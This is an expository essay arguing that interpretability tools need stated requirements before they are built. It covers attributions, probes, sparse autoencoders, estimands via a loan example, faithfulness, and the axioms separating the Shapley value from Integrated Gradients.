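# Writing requirements for interpretability tools before building them

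## What interpretability tools report, and when the right report is unclear

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs. An interpretability tool produces a report on which inputs mattered for a model's decision, which concepts its internal numbers encode, or which parts of the model produced the output. People use these reports to look for faults, to check that a model ignores what it should, and sometimes to learn about the data behind it. Often everyone would agree on what a correct report looks like, but in some cases the right report is unclear even to someone who understands the model completely. If the builder hasn't chosen what the tool should output in those cases, it will output whatever the algorithm happens to produce.

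### Models and activations

A model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until $f(x)$ comes close to the desired answer on many examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_q$ are facts about the patient, such as age and existing conditions. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

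A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces on a given input are its activations. Transformers, the design behind current language models, alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP layer, and its activation on a token is one number. "Component" is a loose term for a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or any other such part.

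### Three kinds of report

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its inputs or components. For the hospital model, it would be a list $e(x) = (e_1(x), \dots, e_q(x))$, with one score for age, one for each existing condition, and so on. Some methods give age the same score for every patient, while others compute a new one for each patient. In an example from the paper that introduced LIME, a popular attribution method, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache score in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue scores against it.

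A concept probe is a small classifier trained to read a named concept from a model's activations. To build one for "this text is in French", a researcher collects French and non-French sentences, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits weights $v$ and an offset $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ is positive for the French ones. On a new sentence, the probe outputs yes or no. It can report only concepts that someone thought to name. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence, because a model may carry information that it never uses.

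A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without being given a list of concepts. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation that varies with the input. For each token, the SAE reports which latents are active and how strongly. A person or another language model later proposes a description of each latent based on the texts that activate it.

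### Superposition, the reason for dictionaries

Reading neurons directly, instead of using a dictionary, looked hopeless because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that did much to popularise SAEs, gave the well-known example of a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them has been superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

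Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Take two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1 and each present with a small probability $p$, and squeeze them into a single number:

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

If $h = 1$, the first feature is present; if $h = -1$, the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. That happens with probability $p^2$, which for $p = 0.01$ is one input in ten thousand. At that value of $p$, a decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ for the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ for the second recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So a network can represent extra features with little loss as long as they are sparse, meaning rarely present, and the decoder is nonlinear.

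A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with each feature lying along one neuron's axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns a vector of activations $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ of latent activations:

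$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the latents, with $d_i$ as the direction of latent $i$, a vector of length one:

$$\hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training minimises, on average over a very large number of recorded activations, the loss

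$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total latent activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The builder picks $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. Later designs mostly change how this original one enforces sparsity. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple encoder because they worried that stronger decoding algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

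The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and includes no term for concepts, so whether the latents match concepts people would recognise has to be checked after training. Sometimes they match rather well. Bricken and colleagues learned a dictionary of 4,096 latents from an MLP layer of 512 neurons, and one of these latents fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. In their random samples, however, the latent failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. This could be a fault or a sensible division of labour between the two latents, and the loss gives no way to tell which.

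This is also why it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature", as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) does. A latent is a piece that the SAE learned, and a feature is a property of the model that the latent may or may not capture. Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for both. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. Without the distinction, readers could mistake either figure for a count of the model's features.

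The case against reading neurons has weakened recently. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But even if individual neurons are readable, a report that lists them can be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that keeping a model's predictions almost unchanged requires about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest.

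### Four unclear cases

Whatever the units, some situations leave it open what the report ought to be. Four small ones recur throughout the subject.

- **Two inputs that always agree.** A hospital model receives each patient's weight twice, once in kilograms and once in pounds. How much of the prediction should an attribution credit to each?
- **Two components, either of which suffices.** Two attention heads both supply the correct answer, so that switching off either one alone changes nothing. Which of them belongs on a list of the components responsible?
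- **"Animal" and "dog".** Every text about a dog is also about an animal. Should a dictionary report "dog" on such a text, or "animal", or both?
- **"Red" and "square".** A model sees a red square. Should the report contain one latent for "red" and another for "square", or a single latent for "red square"?

Knowing every weight in the model would not settle any of these cases. For example, all the facts about the two attention heads are already known, but "responsible" could mean either that removing a head changes the answer or that the head could produce the answer alone, and the two meanings give different lists of responsible heads.

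A tool will still produce a report when the right one is unclear. In an SAE, the pressure towards sparsity favours some reports over others, even though nobody decided that the tool should favour them. As Shi and colleagues point out, representing a combination of two properties with one latent requires fewer active latents than using one for each property. The same pressure can lead to absorption, in which a latent for a general concept doesn't activate because a more specific latent already includes its direction.

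### Requirements and metrics

A requirement specifies, before anyone builds a tool, what the tool must output in a given case. For example, one requirement on attributions is that an input the model's formula never uses gets a score of zero. This requirement is also an axiom, because it is precise enough that one can prove whether a method meets it. An evaluation metric is a number computed from a tool's output, such as the reconstruction error of an SAE or its average number of active latents. People use metrics to rank tools. Metrics can also provide evidence that a tool meets a requirement, once someone has written that requirement.

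In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure and has nothing to do with age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will therefore use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In the simplest version, the first input is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the thing to predict and $x_2$ is unrelated to it, and the best model computes $x_1 + x_2$. The right score for $x_2$ depends on the requirement. It is zero if only inputs with a statistical link to the target may score, but it must be nonzero if the tool has to flag every input that the formula uses.

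Researchers often measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, by deleting the inputs with high scores and seeing how far the model's accuracy falls. Deleting $x_2$ makes accuracy fall, so a method that credits $x_2$ passes. But this metric only applies the second requirement, and a doctor who reads the score as "age is linked to this disease" is still wrong. Several attribution methods also work by deleting inputs, so they have the same limitation as the test.

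The problem also arises for sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, about one token in ten thousand altogether. In the usual check, a language model predicts from a description when the latent will fire. The latent probably never fires on a random sample of text, in which case the check cannot test the description. Zhang and Wang also object more broadly that SAE metrics have accumulated without a stated objective. They propose five criteria for a dictionary and distinguish them from the metrics used as proxies for them.

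Bricken and colleagues did say, in early work, what they wanted from a decomposition. A person should be able to interpret when each feature is active and what it does downstream, the two interpretations should match, and the features should account for much of what the layer does. But they could not find a single number that measured how well a decomposition met these goals. One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, did not match their judgement of which features made sense, and they relied instead on a mix of inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models. Their goals were also too general to determine whether the split Arabic latents were acceptable.

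In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) already found little consensus on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, ranging from experts doing real tasks, through lay people doing simplified ones, to formal proxies with no people involved. All three assess a report that already exists, so the builder still has to decide what a correct one would contain.

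Nine years later, researchers still seem to build first. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% gave any formal definition of what an explanation was meant to achieve. These percentages are rough, since the authors checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

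Writing requirements first would prevent some of this. It would avoid the circularity that Haufe and colleagues describe in LIME, whose inventors never said which features it should highlight. The algorithm became the definition of importance, so it could not be wrong. A requirement fixed in advance would also make it harder for developers to choose, after the fact, a metric on which their own method performs well. And when two tools disagree about the patient's weight in kilograms and pounds, developers could check both tools against the requirement.

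The best argument for building tools before writing requirements is that deep learning itself developed that way, with theory lagging behind practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, and that explanation methods have none. This seems right for tools meant to help a doctor or an auditor. It is less convincing for exploratory work on a model's internals, which they largely exempt from their criticism. Bricken and colleagues, for example, had to train a dictionary before they could discover that two latents would divide the Arabic script between them. Some requirements will only occur to people after a tool has surprised them. Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can prove that a formal requirement captures what its users wanted. They recommend that people from the different professions involved draw up the needs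 and the formal statements together.

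## Deciding which question the tool must answer

People from different professions often want different things from a report on the same model. A specification should therefore begin with the user, the decision that the report will inform, and the quantity that the tool has to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. An estimator approximates the estimand from data, and a tool can do this very well for a quantity that doesn't answer the user's question.

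### One refused loan, three questions

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with the formula

$$f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2 - 10x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt, both in thousands of pounds, and $x_3$ is 1 if the applicant's postcode has a record of defaults and 0 otherwise. The lender grants a loan at 20 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and a flagged postcode scores $40 - 16 - 10 = 14$, so the lender refuses.

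The applicant is deciding whether to reapply and wants to know what she could change to get the loan. The estimand is the smallest change to the inputs she controls that raises her score to 20. Paying off 3,000 pounds of debt would do it, and so would earning 6,000 pounds more. The tool should output this short list. Moving house would also work, so someone has to decide beforehand whether her postcode counts as under her control.

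The developer added the postcode flag on a hunch and is deciding whether to remove it. Here the estimand is the share of past decisions that would change if the flag were 0 for everyone. Suppose 100 past applicants all had this applicant's income and debt, and 50 of them had flagged postcodes. Setting the flag to 0 raises those 50 applicants' scores from 14 points to 24 and changes their decisions, so the tool should output a single number, 50%.

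The auditor is deciding whether to investigate the lender for treating two ethnic groups differently, and needs to know the gap between their refusal rates. If each group has 50 applicants, and 40 from one group and 10 from the other live in flagged postcodes, the refusal rates are 80% and 20%. An attribution over the model's inputs has no entry for ethnicity because the model never receives it, so the auditor has to get that information from elsewhere.

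None of these outputs can replace another. If 25 people from each group lived in flagged postcodes, the auditor's gap would drop to zero, but the developer's 50% and the applicant's list would stay the same. An ordinary attribution, measured from a baseline of zeros, gives income +40, debt −16 and postcode −10. This would show the applicant that debt counted against her most, but not that 3,000 pounds would be enough.

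The three questions also sit on different rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The auditor asks about association (do these two things go together?), the developer about intervention (does changing one change the other, on average?) and the applicant about a counterfactual (would changing one have changed the other in this particular case?). Joshi and colleagues build their analysis on Pearl's rule that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. They also consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a model with no randomness and fully recorded inputs. Anyone can rerun such a model on the same case with one thing changed, though deciding what to hold fixed is harder.

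### What existing methods estimate

Joshi and colleagues go through five families of methods and compare the question that researchers bring to each with the quantity they get back.

| Family | Question researchers bring | Quantity they get |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods, such as saliency maps, SHAP and LIME | Which inputs were responsible for this output? | How far the output moves under small or artificial changes to the input |
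| Probes | Does the model represent this concept? | Whether a simple boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it |
| Activation patching and circuit analysis | Which component produces this behaviour? | The average change in output after overwriting a component's activations |
| SAEs and other decompositions | What are the model's basic units? | A set of directions that scores well on the training loss |
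| Methods with identifiability theorems | Which concepts vary in these data? | Those concepts, up to a stated ambiguity, if the assumptions hold |

An attribution method's answer depends on choices that are not properties of the model, such as the baseline. A saliency map uses gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes. In the loan example, the gradient of the score with respect to debt is −2, but the gradient of the yes-or-no decision is zero, because no tiny change in debt moves the score from 14 points to 20. SHAP averages an input's effect over many subsets of the other inputs. It needs a value function, and marginal and conditional value functions can give different scores. A score for one input can't support a claim about the model's general behavior. To support such a claim, Joshi and colleagues would average the effect of a specified change over a specified population, much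 as the developer did.

As already mentioned, the model may not use the information a probe finds. Patching gives better evidence of use because the researcher changes the model's activations, typically by copying a component's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer changes, that component can alter the behaviour on the prompts tested. The experiment doesn't test whether another set of components could have had the same effect, but researchers often call the result "the circuit", which implies that none could.

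The gap for decompositions is easiest to see in an autoencoder judged only on reconstruction. Let $r$ be its encoder and $q$ its decoder. For any invertible transformation $a$,

$$q(r(x)) = (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big),$$

so the transformed pair reconstructs every input equally well. One solution might have a latent for speech and another for music, while a second solution with the same error mixes speech and music in both. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that only one is left.

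Identifiability means that only one answer meets the stated requirements. It usually takes extra assumptions about the data. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts that vary do so in enough different combinations, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers them, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment changes whenever topic does, the method can't separate the two. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the model computes with the recovered concepts.

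Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, to see how often papers overstate their evidence. Between 47% and 54% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, depending on how conventional phrases are treated. This estimate is rough, partly because the coding rules counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the concept. The annotating models also agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was.

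### Faithfulness and plausibility

After naming the estimand, whoever writes the requirements still has to decide whether the tool's report must be accurate, convincing or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. A system trained to imitate human justifications will tend to give plausible explanations, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

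An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights never reflect how the model reasoned. This tool would meet a requirement to help users spot errors but not a requirement to report which words mattered, and a study of user performance couldn't detect that failure.

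"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model. This goes a little too far, because researchers can build small models whose workings they know in advance and check explanations against them.

Which test of faithfulness is right depends on the question too. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests in use at the time, without endorsing them:

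- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful tool must explain them identically.
- Similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations.
- Each part of the input contributes independently, so erasing the parts with high scores should change the decision.

The first assumption suits the loan applicant. If the lender replaces its model with one that gives every possible application the same score as before, her list should not change. But the assumption is wrong for a developer who wants to find the component behind a fault, because two networks can compute the same function with different parts. The third assumption fails for the patient whose weight appears in both kilograms and pounds.

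Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find some input where the two don't match. A specification could set a tolerance and the range of inputs it applies to. For example, the tool's predicted change in a loan score might have to fall within one point of the actual change for 95% of last year's applications.

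### Connecting methods to uses

Researchers design interpretability methods around technical objectives, such as approximating a model closely with a simpler one. Users have practical goals, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading cue. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Valerie Chen and colleagues put both into one taxonomy and found few established connections between them. They proposed that researchers and users define a problem together, choose candidate methods, and then test whether those methods help with the real task.

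The use also determines how precise the tool has to be. According to Joshi and colleagues, a tool for sorting inputs into two classes can tolerate rotated or stretched directions, as long as a linear boundary still separates the classes. For steering, which pushes a model's activations towards a concept, the tool only has to find the group of dimensions that the concept occupies. For editing a single piece of knowledge, it has to find each element separately. A builder who demands the strictest standard for every use may reject tools that would have been good enough.

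Some researchers would skip the estimand and judge tools by results. In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real task, and they cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed. The two positions are closer than they appear, because choosing a good proxy also requires first saying what the tool is for.

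### Training a model to meet the requirements

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, began with the requirements and then trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet them. They wanted users to be able to ask three questions about any output, and they turned each into an operation:

- **What in the input mattered?** Replace token $i$ with a baseline that means "no information here" and measure the change in the output token's logit, its raw score: $\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$.
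- **Which ideas were responsible?** Split the logit into contributions from concepts and an unexplained remainder: $\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$.
- **Where did the output come from?** Retrieve the training passages whose representations are most similar to the output's.

They then set five conditions. The variables in the report must take part in computing the output. The attribution must predict the effect of an intervention within a tolerance $\xi$, meaning $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted change. The intervention must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. People must find the description of each concept accurate. The reported concepts must account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction.

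Each condition led to a change in training. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Steerling learned to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, which gave it a trained representation of a missing word. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the activation vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

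Here $\hat{k}$ comes from the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ from about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

In training runs spanning three orders of magnitude of computing power, the concept layer lowered performance by a small, fixed amount, and all four of the team's interpretability metrics improved with scale. The full model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged about 58%. The gap was wider after the models were tuned to follow instructions. On a different set of benchmarks, the tuned model scored 34%, against an average of 45% for five such models. The scaling runs are better evidence than these comparisons of how much interpretability reduces performance, because they compare models with and without the concept layer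 on the same data.

Steerling meets its requirements less fully than the headline results suggest. Its concept layer accounts for 88% of the prediction by the team's measure, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. The split into concepts is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, just as an SAE's output plus its reconstruction error is exact. Training added pressure to keep the remainder small and to tie the named concepts to their labels. The retrieved passages resemble the output but, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, didn't necessarily influence it, so they don't really show where the output came from.

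Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc tools, which analyse a model after ordinary training, cannot guarantee these conditions. Training for prediction alone does not require a model to organise its activations into recognisable concepts or to respond sensibly to a missing word. This is a good argument about concepts and missing inputs, but it is much weaker for questions about behaviour. The lender's model had no special training, yet the applicant's list, the developer's percentage and the auditor's gap are all correct, and anyone with access to the model and the right data can check them.

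Building in the requirements doesn't guarantee success either. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against trusting claims of inherent interpretability without testing them, after researchers had cast doubt on attention weights as built-in explanations. Steerling's team, for example, tried to steer the model late in its main training run by adding a concept's direction to its activations. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency, 1.156 against 1.020 on a scale from 0 to 2. Training had not included such additions, which breached the team's own third condition. After further training that included them, the steering score rose to 1.148.

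## Writing attribution requirements as axioms: the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

The loan score in the previous section was easy to divide among its inputs, because its formula is a sum in which each term contains one input. Multiplication is harder. Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1, but neither input can raise it alone. Two well-known methods divide that 1 differently. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. Both methods rest on axioms, and the two lists look almost the same, so it takes some work to find the requirement on which they differ.

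### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might share what its members earn together. A cooperative game has a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ and a value function $v$. For each subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition, $v(S)$ is the amount that coalition could earn without the others, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. A sharing rule gives each player $i$ an amount $\phi_i(v)$. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem concerns rules that satisfy four axioms:

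- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to what the whole group earns: $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- **Symmetry.** If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- **Dummy.** If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- **Additivity.** For any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

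Only one rule satisfies all four. Let the players arrive in a random order, and pay each of them the amount by which $v$ rises when they arrive. A player's share is the average payment over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. The payments in each order add up to $v(N)$, and so do their averages, so the efficiency axiom holds. The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

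The proof that no other rule works starts with unanimity games, in which a coalition earns $c$ if it contains every member of some group $T$, and nothing otherwise. Three axioms determine each player's share in these games. Anyone outside $T$ is a dummy and gets zero by the dummy axiom. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $c/|T|$.

Every other game is a sum of unanimity games. One can find the amounts by working up from the smallest groups, setting $c_T$ to $v(T)$ minus the amounts for all the smaller groups inside $T$. Additivity then fixes the shares in the whole game. With two players, player 1 gets

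$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

which is what player 1 could earn alone plus half the gain from cooperating.

All four axioms are necessary, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. Splitting $v(N)$ equally among all players breaks only dummy. Giving each player its marginal contribution as the players join in one fixed order breaks only symmetry. Giving every player zero breaks only efficiency. A rule that breaks only additivity appears below, where it serves as the best argument for keeping that axiom.

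### From games to models

To use this on a model, treat the inputs as players and decide what the model's output is when some of them are absent. The simplest value function resets absent inputs to the baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}) - f(x').$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting method Baseline Shapley. For $x_1 x_2^2$, the game has $v(\{1\}) = 1 \cdot 0^2 = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = 0 \cdot 1^2 = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. This is a unanimity game with both players in $T$, so each input gets 1/2.

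The version that most people use is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ equals the model's output when every input is present, which is efficiency in another form. Missingness means that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the input's score must not fall. According to their theorem, only the Shapley value has all three.

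As stated, the theorem is false because it leaves out symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi give the counterexample $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with all three inputs equal to 1. A rule that adds the inputs in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 gives the third all the credit. This rule has all three properties, but the Shapley value gives each input 1/3. A developer who checked a tool against the published list could therefore accept one whose scores depend on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. Adding symmetry fixes the theorem, since H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and a form of consistency single out the Shapley value. But the faulty version still circulates, for instance in an appendix to *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

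Shapley values are also hard to compute. There are $2^d$ coalitions for $d$ inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, samples coalitions and estimates the scores by weighted regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

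### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wrote down requirements first and then built a method to meet them. They no longer trusted experiments to choose between methods, because no test they could think of separated errors in the attribution from errors in the model or oddities in the altered data. For example, if a score drops after someone alters the pixels that a method ranks highest, the method could be right, or the altered image could simply be unlike anything in the training data.

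They began with two axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input differs from the baseline in one place only, and the outputs differ, the input that changed must get a nonzero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions.

Plain gradients fail the first axiom. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and move $x$ from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only input gets no credit.

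Methods that pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer tend to fail the second axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for DeepSHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. If a network computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ as $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This difference is a fault if the question is about inputs, but not if a developer is looking for the component behind a bug, as the previous section noted.

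Integrated Gradients keeps the gradient, which does not depend on implementation, and avoids the flat spots by adding gradients up along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

By the chain rule, the terms for all the inputs add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is efficiency, and it implies sensitivity, because when only one input has changed, that input must receive the whole difference. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time. The method also satisfies dummy, additivity and a symmetry axiom, under which two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes $f$ and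 they have equal values in both $x$ and $x'$.

For $x_1 x_2^2$, both inputs equal $t$ along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2 = t^2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2 x_1 x_2 = 2t^2$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$.

### Which requirement separates one half from one third

Both answers sum to 1, so efficiency doesn't rule out either one, and neither does dummy or additivity. The two methods use different symmetry axioms. Shapley's is defined on the game, which contains only the outputs with each input fully present or fully absent. In those four outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ behave alike, so they must receive equal attributions. The axiom for Integrated Gradients is defined on the whole function, where swapping the inputs can change the output ($f(1,2) = 4$ but $f(2,1) = 2$), so it doesn't require equal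 attributions here.

The game for $x_1 x_2^2$ is the same as the game for $x_1 x_2$ or $x_1^{100} x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider an equal split naive for $x_1^{100} x_2$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 for that function, in proportion to its exponent.

With continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy the four classical axioms, so Sundararajan and Najmi add more. One is affine scale invariance, which means that changing the units or the zero point of an input, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves its score alone. Both methods satisfy it. They part over two others:

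- **Demand monotonicity.** If the output never falls when input $i$ rises, then raising $i$ must not lower its score. With the axioms above, this leads to Baseline Shapley.
- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs' values. This leads to Integrated Gradients.

Proportionality covers only functions of $x_1 + x_2$, but additivity carries it to $x_1 x_2^2$. Expand

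$$(x_1 + x_2)^3 = x_1^3 + 3x_1^2 x_2 + 3x_1 x_2^2 + x_2^3$$

and suppose the inputs are $a$ and $b$. Proportionality gives the first input $a(a+b)^2 = a^3 + 2a^2 b + ab^2$. By dummy and efficiency, it gets all of $x_1^3$ and none of $x_2^3$. That leaves $2a^2b$ from the second term and $ab^2$ from the third. Scale invariance makes each share the same fraction for every $a$ and $b$, so the terms have to match one by one. The first input therefore gets $ab^2$ out of $3ab^2$, or one third of $x_1 x_2^2$.

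Baseline Shapley splits both middle terms in half. At $(5,1)$ the cube is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46.

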